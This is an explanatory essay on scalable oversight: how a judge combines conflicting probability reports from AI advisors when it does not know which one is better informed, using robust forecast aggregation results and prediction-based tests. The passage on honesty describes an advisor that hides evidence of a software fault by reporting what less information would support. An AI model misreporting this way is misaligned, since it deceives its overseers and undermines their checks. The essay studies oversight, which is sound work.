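# Overseeing several AI advisors when it is unknown which one knows more

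## What does it mean for one AI advisor to know more than another?

An advisor is an AI system that reports an answer or a probability to a judge, the person or weaker AI model who has to settle on a final answer. Two advisors sometimes give conflicting answers to the same question, which can happen because they make different mistakes. The harder case is when one advisor may have seen everything the other has seen and more, but the judge can't tell which advisor that is. A judge who could tell would simply adopt that advisor's answer.

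This problem is part of scalable oversight, which studies how a weaker judge can supervise systems that know more or can do more than it can. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one approach, in which a chain of AI models aligns and monitors increasingly capable ones. The agenda leaves open how to model "more capable".

In debate, two advisors argue for opposing answers and a judge decides who wins. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed training AI systems this way, in the hope that a judge who could not work out the answer alone could still follow an argument as it narrowed to a single checkable claim. In consultancy, a single advisor argues for an answer while the judge questions the advisor. The experimenter assigns the answer in some versions, but the advisor picks it in open consultancy. Both protocols start from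 the assumption that the judge knows less than the advisors. It is a further complication when one advisor also knows more than another.

### How AI advisors come to hold different information

Copies of one model can easily start with different information. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for the coding tool Claude Code, describes helper agents that each work in a separate context window (the text available to a model), with their own instructions and tools, and return only a summary. Two of the built-in kinds start without the project's instruction files or a snapshot of the state of the code, to keep them fast and cheap. Most other kinds load both. So two helpers in the same session, which may run the same model, can start out differing only in whether they have the instruction files and the snapshot.

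Training cutoffs produce a looser version of the same thing. A model whose training data end later has usually seen events that an older model has not. But developers also change the rest of the data between versions, so the newer model may not have seen everything the older one saw. Users of commercial services often cannot guess how the models' information differs, because a provider may attach search results, a private database or earlier conversations to a question without showing the user any of it.

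*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that unequal information is built into any arrangement where one agent hands out tasks and collects the results. The supervising agent cannot see the other agents' context windows or read their parameters in any useful way, and it sees only selected parts of their reasoning, or none. It could monitor everything they do, but that would use up effort it meant to save by delegating.

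Information can be unequal even when no advisor has all of it. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decision problems in which every AI agent gets some shared facts plus a private clue. The group does well only if the agents share their clues in discussion. Human groups are bad at this and mostly talk about what everybody already knows, and groups of language models have much the same trouble. If one advisor already has all the evidence, pooling information adds nothing, and the judge has to work out which advisor that is.

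### Two reviewers and a software release

Suppose two AI reviewers assess whether a software release has a serious fault. Both have read the code, and one has also read the test logs. One reviewer puts the chance of a fault at 20%, the other at 70%, and a judge has to decide whether to ship. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar system in current use, in which several agents search a code change for bugs in parallel and a human decides whether to approve it.

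The numbers below come from *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018), but the example of code and logs does not. The chance of a fault is 1/2 before anyone reads the code or the logs. Reading the code alone changes a reader's estimate to 0.2 or 0.8, equally often, and reading the logs moves it further.

| Report from the code alone | Report from the code and the logs | Chance of that report, given the code-only report | Chance of the pair overall |
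|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 5/7 | 5/14 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 2/7 | 2/14 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 5/7 | 5/14 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2/7 | 2/14 |

If one reviewer reported 20% and the other 70%, a judge who had this table would know which to believe. A reviewer who has read only the code never reports 70%, so that answer must come from the reviewer with the logs, and it is the right answer given all the evidence. But the judge does not have the table. As far as the judge knows, the code looks alarming enough to justify 70%, and the logs lowered the other reviewer's estimate to 20%.

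### Reports, loss and regret

The table is an example of an information structure, meaning the joint probabilities of the true state (fault or no fault) and what each advisor observes. Arieli and colleagues assume that the advisors start from the same prior probability, update it by Bayes' rule on what they observe, and report the resulting probability. The judge sees only these reports and has no history with either advisor.

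An advisor is calibrated if the events to which it gives probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. Both reviewers are calibrated. Among releases that the code-only reviewer puts at 20%, five in seven never have a fault and two in seven have one 70% of the time, so 20% have a fault overall. A reviewer who ignored the code and said 50% about every release would also be calibrated. Calibration is therefore a poor guide to which reviewer has seen more.

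A better measure is squared loss, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a fault as 1 and no fault as 0. A report of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 if there is a fault and 0.49 if there isn't. An advisor minimizes its expected loss by reporting the probability it actually believes. In the example, the average loss is 0.25 for the reviewer who always says 50%, 0.16 for the code-only reviewer, and 0.06 for the reviewer with the logs. Reading the logs therefore lowers the average loss by 0.10 compared with reading only the code.

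Regret applies the same measure to the judge. It is the judge's expected loss minus the loss of someone who knew the information structure and saw everything the advisors saw. If all the evidence together supports probability *p* and the judge says *f*, the judge's expected loss is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²,

which is smallest at *f* = *p*, where it equals *p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting leaves (*f* − *p*)². So a judge who says 20% when the full evidence supports 70% expects to lose 0.46 where 0.21 was possible, and the difference of 0.25 is just the square of the half-unit error. Regret is the average of such squared errors over everything that could have happened. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) adds a simplification for the case where one advisor has seen everything: a fully informed person would just repeat that advisor's report, so regret measures how far the judge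 lands from it.

Since the judge does not know which information structure is the real one, Arieli and colleagues score each rule for combining reports by its largest regret under any permitted structure. This standard is demanding, arguably too demanding for a judge who has some idea of what test logs usually contain, but it does not require the judge to guess which structure is real.

### What the better-informed advisor can do that the other cannot

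Information is nested when one advisor, the better-informed one, has seen everything the other has seen, plus something more. Researchers call such information Blackwell-ordered, after the statistician David Blackwell, who worked out how to compare sources of evidence without deciding in advance what the evidence will be used for.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one source of evidence more informative than another if, for any decision, a person can use it to achieve every pattern of losses they could achieve with the other. This is always true when one advisor has all the information the other has, because it can report whatever the other would. The reviewer with both the code and the logs, for example, can ignore the logs and report 0.2 or 0.8 exactly as the reviewer with only the code would.

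A source that knows less cannot imitate one that knows more. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example in which the richer source has three possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state of the world and the reverse in the other. Replacing the middle outcome with one of its neighbours, chosen by a coin flip, produces a poorer source with two outcomes, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 in the first state and the reverse in the other. A computer search finds this way of turning the richer source into the poorer one, but finds no way to do the opposite. Starting from even odds, the poorer source can never justify more than 75% confidence about the state, while the richer one sometimes justifies about 86%, and adding randomness to the poorer source cannot close that gap.

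The less-informed advisor can copy how often the other reports each number, but not the accuracy of those reports. A code-only reviewer who believes the probability of a fault is 0.2 could roll a seven-sided die and announce 0 on five faces and 0.7 on the other two. It would then give each answer as often as the reviewer with the logs does. But a fault would turn up in 20% of the releases it called safe and in 20% of those it called risky. A judge who hears only one answer about one release cannot detect this.

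*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states Blackwell's theorem as the equivalence of three conditions: the poorer source is a noisy version of the richer one, which someone with the richer source can imitate by adding noise; every strategy open to someone with the poorer source is open to someone with the richer; and every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior and any losses, finds the richer source at least as useful. Blackwell's 1951 paper proved the full equivalence only for questions with two possible states, such as whether there is a fault. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) dropped a restriction to evidence with finitely many possible outcomes.

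The ordering is only partial, meaning that some pairs of advisors can't be ranked. If one reviewer had read only the code and another only the logs, the code would typically be more useful for some decisions and the logs for others, so neither reviewer would count as better informed.

### More accurate, or has seen everything?

*Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "more informed". One party's information may be more accurate than the other's, or that party may have observed everything the other observed and more. Blackwell's ordering captures the first meaning. Nested information, as used here, is the second, which is the stronger claim. A reviewer who ran a very thorough test suite but never opened the code might be more accurate for every purpose than one who only read the code, and still not know what the code looks like.

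When one of two advisors is more accurate in Blackwell's sense, a pair of nested observations with the same accuracies can always be constructed, where the more accurate advisor sees everything the other sees. But a judge cannot infer from this that the more accurate advisor actually saw what the other saw. With more advisors, such a construction is not always possible. Brooks and colleagues give an example with four sources of evidence, in which one is more accurate than two middle ones and each of those is more accurate than a fourth. No observations with the same accuracies can be nested in that order.

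Actual nesting brings a useful regularity, the averaging property: a less-informed advisor's expectation of the other's report equals its own report. In the example, a reviewer who has read only the code and believes 0.2 expects the reviewer with the logs to say 0 with probability 5/7 and 0.7 with probability 2/7, and

5/7 × 0 + 2/7 × 0.7 = 0.2.

After an estimate of 0.8, the sum is 5/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 0.3 = 0.8. The two match because a reviewer who expected the logs to raise a well-reasoned estimate on average would already have grounds to raise it. The code-only reviewer can be quite sure that the logs will change the estimate, but has no reason to expect them to raise or lower it on average. The reviewer with the logs has also read the code, so it can work out what the other will report without averaging over possibilities.

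An advisor can expect a more accurate advisor's report to differ, on average, from its own belief if the more accurate one has not seen all of its evidence. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (2025) gives an example in which a weaker source leads to a belief of 1/4 or 3/4, equally often, and a stronger one leads to 0, 1/2 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the stronger evidence contains the weaker, someone at 1/4 expects the better-informed belief to be 0 or 1/2 with equal chances, which averages to 1/4. If the two advisors instead gather their evidence separately, with independent errors, someone at 1/4 expects the other's report to average 3/8. The other advisor has not seen the evidence that lowered the belief to 1/4, so its expected report stays closer to the starting point of 1/2.

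### More information, more ability, better calibration, more honesty

In everyday use, saying that an AI system "knows more" can mean several things, which a judge should distinguish. The theory so far describes only one of them, information, which is what the advisor has seen. Blackwell's imitation argument relies on the assumption that whoever has the evidence can extract everything from it.

Real advisors differ in ability as well as in knowledge. A small model may have the logs and still overlook the one failing test that matters, while a large model finds the fault from the code alone. OpenAI's work on debate explicitly distinguished the two, and its first experiment used debaters who knew more than the judge in place of debaters who were more capable. The debaters saw a whole handwritten digit, while the judge saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. A gap in knowledge is much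 easier to set up in an experiment than a gap in ability, but findings about one may not carry over to the other.

An advisor can be better calibrated than another and still know less. The code-only reviewer is perfectly calibrated but less informed than a reviewer with the logs. The reviewer with the logs might be overconfident, saying 5% where the evidence supports 15%, and still be better at separating sound releases from faulty ones. A judge who knew about the overconfidence could correct for it, but no correction to the code-only reports would recover the information in the logs.

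An advisor is honest if its report matches what it believes. Rauba and colleagues stress that unequal information does no harm by itself as long as the agents report truthfully, but becomes a problem when an agent also has aims of its own. They borrow the economist's example of a used-car seller who knows the car is bad and has an incentive to hide it. An advisor with a similar incentive can imitate one that knows less. If the logs point to a fault but the reviewer who read them wants the release to go out, it can report the 20% that the code alone would support. The judge can't distinguish that report from an honest one by a reviewer who never saw the logs.

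## How should a judge combine two answers with nothing else to go on?

In the software example one reviewer says 20% and the other 70%, and the right answer is the report of whichever one is better informed. Call the reviewers A and B. The judge is missing only one number, the probability *q* that A is better informed given both reports, and the best answer is

*q* × A's report + (1 − *q*) × B's report.

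The reports themselves can change *q*. A judge with the table from the example could determine *q* from reports of 20% and 70%, but without the table, the same reports could justify any *q* between 0 and 1.

### What it costs not to know who is better informed

Suppose the judge knows *q* and gives this best answer. With probability *q* the right answer was A's report, and the judge missed it by (1 − *q*) times the gap between the two reports. With probability 1 − *q* it was B's, and the judge missed it by *q* times the gap. The expected squared error is

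*q*(1 − *q*)² × gap² + (1 − *q*)*q*² × gap² = *q*(1 − *q*) × gap².

For reports of 0.2 and 0.7, the gap is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. In the table below, *q* is the probability that the reviewer who reported 0.7 is better informed.

| *q* | Best answer | Expected loss from not knowing who is better informed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.0625 |
| 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.0469 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.0225 |
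| 0.99 | 0.695 | 0.0025 |

The judge's loss from not knowing which advisor knows more grows with the square of the gap between their reports, so small disagreements hardly matter. If the reports are 0.2 and 0.3, the loss is at most 0.0025.

A real judge will have only a rough idea of *q*. Giving A's report a weight *w* instead of the correct *q* raises the loss to

[*q*(1 − *q*) + (*w* − *q*)²] × gap².

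Modest mistakes in *q* therefore add little to the expected loss. With a gap of 0.5, treating a *q* of 0.9 as 0.8 adds only 0.0025. Plain averaging gives an expected loss of a quarter of the squared gap, whatever *q* is, while adopting A's report gives (1 − *q*) times the squared gap. So a judge who is more than 75% sure that A is better informed does better to follow A than to average the two reports.

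### Averaging and following the bolder advisor

A judge with no basis for estimating *q* needs a fixed rule that turns any two reports into an answer. Arieli and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a game against an imagined opponent who knows the rule and picks the information structure that makes it perform worst. They start with two obvious rules.

One option is to average the reports. The opponent's best reply is to pair an advisor who knows nothing with one who knows everything. The prior is 1/2, the first advisor says 1/2, and the second correctly says 0 or 1. The average is then 1/4 or 3/4, always 1/4 away from the truth, so the regret is 1/16, or 0.0625. The regret can't be higher because the average differs from the better-informed advisor's report by half the gap between the two reports, which makes the regret a quarter of the average squared gap. For nested advisors, that average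 squared gap is exactly the amount by which the extra information lowers squared loss, which is never more than 1/4.

In that example the judge should have followed the advisor who said 0 or 1, since an advisor who updates correctly reports certainty only when it is certain. Always following the report further from 1/2 would achieve this, but it fails in the software example, where the code-only report is sometimes 0.2 when the right answer is the other advisor's 0.7, or 0.8 when the right answer is the other advisor's 0.3. One of these conflicts occurs in two releases out of seven, and each time the judge follows the code-only report and misses the right answer by 0.5. The regret is therefore at least 2/7 × 0.25, or about 0.0714, which is higher than the worst-case regret of averaging.

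The rule fails because an advisor's confidence depends on what its evidence shows as well as on how much evidence it has. A reviewer who had read only the code was fairly confident that the release was sound, but one who had also read the logs was worried and only 70% sure of their answer.

### Weighting by precision

Arieli and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that gives the report further from 1/2 more of the weight, but not all of it. They measure a report *x* by its precision,

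φ(*x*) = 1 / (*x*(1 − *x*)),

which is one divided by the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability *x*. Precision is lowest at 1/2, where it is 4, and grows without limit towards 0 and 1. For reports *a* and *b*, the rule's answer is

(φ(*a*)*a* + φ(*b*)*b*) / (φ(*a*) + φ(*b*)) if the reports are at most 0.4 apart, and

(√φ(*a*) *a* + √φ(*b*) *b*) / (√φ(*a*) + √φ(*b*)) if they are further apart.

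The judge adopts any report of exactly 0 or 1. (One advisor saying 0 while the other says 1 has probability zero, so the answer there makes no difference.)

The reports 0.2 and 0.7 have precisions of 6.25 and 4.76. They are 0.5 apart, so the weights are the square roots, 2.5 and 2.18, and the answer is

(2.5 × 0.2 + 2.18 × 0.7) / (2.5 + 2.18) ≈ 0.433.

For the closer pair 0.2 and 0.5, the first formula gives 0.317, while averaging would give 0.35. The rule has a small jump where the formulas meet. Reports of 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.36, but raising the second report to just above 0.6 gives 0.38.

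The square-root formula is the *q* formula with a pessimistic value of *q*. Arieli and colleagues derived it from structures in which the less-informed advisor reports one of two values, and the better-informed advisor either becomes certain or moves to the other value. A judge who hears both values can't be sure which advisor moved. The opponent can choose how often the less-informed advisor starts at each value, and the choice that hurts the judge most makes *q* proportional to the square root of precision. So a judge who applies the rule to answers of 20% and 70% acts as if the reviewer who said 20% had a 53% chance of being better informed.

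That derivation assumes the opponent moves first. If the judge commits to the square-root formula first, the opponent can sometimes do more damage by choosing different frequencies, but only when the two reports are less than 0.4 apart. Arieli and colleagues arrived at the heavier weights for close reports through simulations.

The table compares the rules, and adds a judge who ignores both reviewers and always says 1/2.

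| Rule | Answer to 0.2 and 0.7 | Regret in the software example | Largest regret under nested information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Follow the report further from 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.0714 | at least 0.0714 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.0625 |
| Weight by precision | 0.433 | 0.0204 | 0.0225 |

In the software example, precision weighting does only slightly better than averaging, and its answer of 0.433 is still far from the correct 0.7. Its advantage over averaging is mostly in the worst case.

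### Why no rule does better than 0.0225

The smallest possible worst-case regret is exactly (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225. (It nearly equals the loss for *q* = 0.9 in the earlier table only by coincidence.) Arieli and colleagues prove that no rule can get below this value by describing a situation in which every rule has at least this much regret.

The prior is 1/2, and a fair coin decides which of two advisors gets extra evidence. The less-informed advisor reports *x* or 1 − *x* with equal probability, where *x* is below 1/2. If the less-informed advisor reports *x*, the better-informed advisor reports 0 with probability (1 − 2*x*)/(1 − *x*) and 1 − *x* with probability *x*/(1 − *x*). If the less-informed advisor reports 1 − *x*, the better-informed advisor reports 1 or *x* with those same probabilities, respectively.

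A judge who hears a 0 or a 1 knows what to do. But with probability *x*/(1 − *x*) the judge hears *x* from one advisor and 1 − *x* from the other. Either of them could have started at its own value while the other moved, and the two stories are equally likely, so *q* is exactly 1/2. The best answer is 1/2, which misses the right one by 1/2 − *x*. The regret is

*x*/(1 − *x*) × (1/2 − *x*)².

A smaller *x* makes the conflict more severe but rarer, so the regret peaks at an intermediate value. The regret is about 0.018 at *x* = 0.1 and 0.017 at *x* = 0.3. Setting its derivative to zero gives 2*x*² − 3*x* + 1/2 = 0, whose solution below 1/2 is *x* = (3 − √5)/4, about 0.191. At this peak, the conflict occurs 23.6% of the time, the judge's error is 0.309, and the regret is 0.236 × 0.309² ≈ 0.0225.

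In the reviewer example, a reviewer would estimate a 19% or an 81% chance of a fault from the code. The logs would then either show for certain whether there is a fault or change the estimate from one of those numbers to the other. On nearly a quarter of releases, the judge would hear one estimate of 19% and one of 81% and have no way to choose between them.

In this proof, the judge can know the prior, the value of *x*, and every probability in the structure, but not the result of the coin flip that decides who gets the extra evidence. So in the worst case, learning more about software faults in general, or about what test logs usually contain, would not help the judge. Only information about which advisor has the logs would help. The advisors themselves can supply it. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Kong, 2024) shows that regret falls to zero if the judge can also ask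 each advisor to predict the other's report.

The other half of the result, that precision weighting's regret never exceeds 0.0225, rests partly on numerical work. Arieli and colleagues first prove that the opponent needs only simple structures, in which the less-informed advisor always reports the same number and the better-informed one moves to one of two others, so there are only three numbers to search over. They divided the possibilities into four regions, according to whether each move is larger or smaller than 0.4, and used Matlab to find the largest regret in each. The overall maximum was exactly the lower bound. It occurs in a structure where the less-informed advisor always says 0.191 and the better-informed one says 0 or 0.809, and in its mirror image. Because the lower bound was proved by hand, the exact match makes a numerical error unlikely.

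The square root of 0.0225 is 0.15, so in the worst case the judge is typically about 15 percentage points from the right answer. That is tolerable for many purposes, but it is an average over all cases. In the structure from the proof, the judge is exactly right most of the time but 31 points off whenever the advisors disagree.

### When the advisors gathered their evidence separately

All of this depends on one advisor having seen everything the other has. Suppose the chance of a fault was 50% before anyone looked, and both reviewers now put it at 70%. Under nested information, the right answer is 70%, whichever reviewer is better informed. But if the reviewers ran separate tests with independent errors, two reports of 70% are stronger evidence than one.

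The advisors' information is conditionally independent if, once the true state is fixed, what one advisor saw gives no further clue to what the other saw. In that case, the judge should multiply the odds from the two reports and divide by the prior odds. For example, if both advisors report 70%, each report gives odds of 7 to 3. With prior odds of 1, the combined odds are 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.845. If the information is instead nested, meaning that one advisor knows everything the other knows, the judge's answer should never fall outside the range of the two reports.

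The correct answer also depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior chance of a fault | Right answer to 70% and 70%, nested | Right answer to 70% and 70%, conditionally independent |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.845 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the combined estimate is much lower than either reviewer's 70% because the prior was 90%. Each reviewer found separate evidence against a fault, and the two pieces together lower the estimate more than either does alone.

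A judge who multiplies the odds from the two reports counts the prior twice, because each advisor has already included it. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* gives an example with a prior of 0.8 and two reports of 8/9. Multiplying the odds gives 98.5%, while the correct answer is 94.1%.

So the judge lacks a different piece of information in each setting. With conditionally independent evidence, a judge who knew the prior could compute the right answer from the reports alone, without knowing which advisor was more accurate. With nested evidence, knowing the prior doesn't help in the worst case, but a judge who knew which advisor was better informed could just use that advisor's answer.

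Arieli and colleagues' rule for the independent case uses the average of the two reports in place of the unknown prior. Its worst-case regret is 0.0260, and a small adjustment to the average lowers that to 0.0250. In *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) used a computer to search for a rule by playing the judge against an opponent over many rounds, and reduced the regret to 0.0226. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* got just below 0.0226 with a short formula that adds the logarithms of the two reports' odds and multiplies the sum by 0.5168.

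These results are almost the best possible, because no rule for conditionally independent advisors can get below (5√5 − 11)/8, the same number as in the nested case. The proof is different because the opponent here hides the prior, which is either 0.191 or 0.809. If both advisors report 1/2, each has found evidence that either raised the low prior or lowered the high one. The right answer is 0.809 in the first case and 0.191 in the second, but the judge cannot tell which case applies.

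For answers of 0.2 and 0.7, the stand-in rule gives 0.416, the logarithmic formula gives 0.431, and precision weighting gives 0.433. These results are so close that a judge who doesn't know which setting applies need not worry much about which rule to use. The harder problem is that the right answer varies much more between settings. It is 0.2 or 0.7 if the information is nested, and about 0.37 if it is independent and the prior is even.

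### When anything is possible

If the judge can't rule out any information structure, the reports may be worthless. Suppose a program fails only if its client and server use different date formats, and each is equally likely to use either of two formats. One reviewer has read the client's code and the other the server's. Each correctly reports a 50% chance of a fault. Together they know enough to be certain, but the judge always hears 50% from both and can do no better than repeat it. The judge's expected loss is 1/4, while someone who had read both pieces of code would have no loss.

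Arieli and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to prove that no rule has a worst-case regret below 1/4 when the structure is unrestricted. A judge who ignores the advisors and always says 1/2 is guaranteed a regret of at most 1/4.

The limit of 1/4 holds even in a fairer comparison, where the imaginary rival knows the information structure but hears only the reports, as the judge does, instead of seeing the code. Arieli and colleagues showed this by altering the example so that each advisor reports slightly more or slightly less than 1/2. In one version, matching reports mean that there is a fault, and in another they mean that there isn't. A rival who knows which version applies is always right, while the judge still can't do better than an answer near 1/2.

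Assuming nested information therefore cuts the guaranteed regret from 0.25 to 0.0225, but a judge loses that guarantee if the assumption is wrong. It is wrong when two reviewers each hold half the answer, which is realistic, particularly where AI agents have divided a task between them.

### When the advisors can only see the risk

In Arieli and colleagues' independent case, the advisors have evidence about the outcome itself. Often, though, the evidence is about an underlying condition that only makes the outcome more or less likely. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* gives the example of a hospital doctor who has to combine an AI system's risk score with a specialist's judgment. The patient belongs to either a low-risk or a high-risk group, and both advisors have evidence about which one. The doctor doesn't know the risk in either group, and it may differ between hospitals.

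This makes no difference if the information is nested. The right answer is still the better-informed advisor's report, regardless of what it is based on, so the same precision rule still guarantees 0.0225. With no restriction on the information structure, the limit is still 1/4.

It does make conditionally independent advisors harder to combine. The paper proves that no rule can get below 31/1326, or about 0.0234, and finds that its logarithmic formula reaches 0.0255 if the multiplier is raised to 0.585. The rule that uses the average report in place of the prior worsens from 0.0260 to 0.0311.

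The proof shows that the same disagreement can have different right answers. In one hospital, low-risk patients have a risk of 0 and high-risk patients have a risk of 5/6. In another, the risks are 1/6 and 1. In both hospitals, each advisor's evidence leads it to report either 1/6 or 5/6. Suppose one advisor reports 1/6 and the other 5/6. In the first hospital, only a high-risk patient can produce a report of 5/6, so the right answer is 5/6. In the second, only a low-risk patient can produce a report of 1/6, so the right answer is 1/6.

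The same paper considers a judge who also knows how often each advisor gives each possible report. This knowledge eliminates the regret if the information is nested, but leaves it at 1/4 if the information structure is unrestricted.

### Advisors who are calibrated, and advisors who are not

The results so far assume that advisors update by Bayes' rule from a shared prior. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, assume only that each advisor is calibrated, and allow any number of advisors. Their example divides a period into three equal parts. One forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain on each day of the first two parts and 2/3 on each day of the last. The other gives 2/3 in the first part and 1/3 in the last two. Both are calibrated, so it must rain on two thirds of the days in each of the first and last parts, and never in the middle part, when both forecasters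 say 1/3.

A judge who looked only at the two numbers from one day could not discover this, because it depends on how often each pair of reports occurs. A judge who knows those frequencies can find the best decision rule that calibration alone can guarantee by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. That rule does at least as well as following the best single forecaster, though often not as well as knowing the full information structure. The example also shows that two calibrated advisors need not be nested, meaning that one has seen everything the other has. If these two forecasters were nested, rain would follow a shared report of 1/3 a third of the time.

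A combination of calibrated reports is usually not calibrated itself. In the software example, the precision rule gives 0.433 for reports of 0.2 and 0.7, but 70% of those releases have a fault. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, look for combinations that are calibrated and at least as informative as a chosen advisor. One of their examples has three equally common kinds of case. The first advisor reports 0.3 for the first two kinds and 0.7 for the third, and the second reports 0.1 for the first kind and 0.6 for the other two. Simple arithmetic on these reports gives the true rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, so the combination is better than either advisor.

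To combine advisors this way, the judge must know how common each kind of case is and how each advisor reports on it, which is far more information than two numbers. Tang and Zhang's method is fast if the combined advisor can randomize its reports. If it can't randomize, even deciding whether any improvement exists is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large instance.

People, at least, are often not calibrated, and a common error is to neglect the base rate. Suppose a disease affects 15% of people and a test for it is right 80% of the time. After a positive result the chance of disease is 41%, but many people say 80%. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) studies two conditionally independent advisors who both make this mistake to some degree. The parameter λ is how much of the prior they take into account, from 0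 for none to 1 for correct updating.

The judge's smallest achievable regret is V-shaped in λ and almost zero at λ = 0.5, where the judge can avoid double counting the prior. Each advisor then includes half of the prior, measured in log-odds, so adding their log-odds includes it exactly once, and the judge doesn't need to know the prior. A judge who doesn't know λ can use a compromise rule whose worst-case regret is at most 0.013 above the best achievable for the true λ.

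The benefit doesn't apply to nested information. There the right answer is the better-informed advisor's report, so there is no double counting to cancel, and ignoring the base rate only makes that report wrong. In the disease example, the better-informed advisor would say 80% instead of 41%, and a judge who correctly chose to follow that advisor would adopt the error.

Kong and colleagues also collected predictions from people across tens of thousands of information structures. Some people ignored the base rate, some updated correctly, and some reported only the base rate. Across the full sample, plain averaging did better than the whole family of rules designed to correct for the prior. Some of those rules beat averaging, but only when the researchers restricted the data to predictions that showed base-rate neglect. A worst-case guarantee depends on its assumptions about the advisors, so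 this experiment is a reason to be cautious about applying the precision rule to AI systems whose reports nobody has checked for calibration.

### More than two advisors

The *q* formula extends to any number of advisors, as long as one of them has seen everything the others have. The best answer is the average of the reports, each weighted by the probability that its advisor is the best-informed one. The loss from not knowing which advisor that is equals the average squared distance between the reports and that answer, using the same weights. More advisors can't lower the limit of 0.0225, because the opponent can always add ones who know nothing and repeat the prior. Arieli and colleagues' proof that precision weighting achieves the limit covers only two advisors.

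One analysis found that when advisors are conditionally independent and have equally good evidence, a judge can do worse with many of them than with two. As the number of advisors grows, the worst-case regret approaches 1/4, so the judge might as well ignore them all. Suppose every advisor says either 1/4 or 3/4. About three quarters of them will say 3/4 if the prior probability of a fault is 1/2 and there is a fault, but also if the prior is 7/10 and there is no fault. A judge who doesn't know the prior can't tell these cases apart, however many advisors there are. Regret grows with the number of advisors because someone who knew the prior could use their answers to work out the truth almost perfectly. The analysis's formula for the limit, 1/4 − 3√(log *n*/*n*) for *n* advisors, only rises above zero at around a thousand advisors, so it is of little use for a judge with five.

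Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, have more useful results for small groups. Their results cover any information structure in which, roughly, each additional advisor's information is worth less than the last, a condition they call projective substitutes. This excludes puzzles like the client and server, where all the value comes with the second piece of information. They measure a rule by the share of the possible improvement over the prior that it is guaranteed to achieve.

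| Number of advisors | Follow one at random | Average the reports | Average, then move away from a known prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 52.0% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 33.6% | 41.2% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 24.8% | 31.4% |

With two advisors, the figures for averaging and for moving away from the prior are the best that any rule can achieve with the same knowledge. For larger groups, averaging is close to the best a judge can do with only the reports. In the last column, the judge pushes the average further from the prior by a fixed factor, because each advisor's report leaves out evidence that the others have. The right push depends on how much their evidence overlaps, ranging from none if they have all seen the same thing to a large one if their evidence is independent. Neyman and Roughgarden show that no single factor suits both cases, even if the judge knows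 the prior.

The guarantees weaken as the group grows because the judge is compared with someone who has every advisor's evidence. Asking each advisor for more than one number may partly solve this. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* that richer questions let a judge combine answers optimally when the evidence comes in independent pieces and advisors share some of them.

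## Can the judge find out by asking each advisor about the other?

The limit of 0.0225 that Arieli and colleagues proved applies only while the judge can't tell which advisor has the extra evidence, but the advisors often know. The judge could ask each advisor what it has read, but would have to understand the answers well enough to compare them, which is hard if the evidence is technical or the judge doesn't know what evidence exists. The judge could instead ask each advisor to predict what the other will say. This is called a second-order question, and it avoids the difficulty because the judge only has to compare numbers.

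### The prediction test

Suppose the judge asks each reviewer for the chance of a fault, and then for the average report it expects from the other reviewer. The reviewer who has read only the code reports 0.2 and, by the averaging property, expects the other's report to average 0.2 too. The reviewer who has also read the logs reports 0.7 but predicts 0.2 for the other, because it knows what the code alone supports.

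| Reviewer | Own report | Prediction of the other's report |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Code and logs | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both predictions equal the less-informed report. So the advisor whose prediction differs from its own report is better informed, and the judge adopts 0.7.

This works for any nested information. Call what both advisors have seen *s*, and the extra evidence *t*. The less-informed advisor reports P(fault | *s*). Its expectation of the other's report is

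Σ P(*t* | *s*) × P(fault | *s*, *t*) = P(fault | *s*), summing over every possible *t*,

which is its own report. The better-informed advisor has seen *s*, so it can compute P(fault | *s*) and predict it exactly. This is the proof behind Kong's result that predictions eliminate the regret. If both advisors report the same number, the test identifies nobody, but then the judge doesn't need to know who is better informed.

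Real predictions will be slightly off, so a practical judge would pick the advisor whose prediction came closer to the other's report. Suppose the reviewer with the logs predicts 0.25 and is off by 0.05, while the code-only reviewer predicts 0.22 and is off by 0.48. The judge would pick the reviewer with the logs. Small errors can mislead the judge only when the two reports are close together, and then a wrong choice makes little difference.

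### The exchange test

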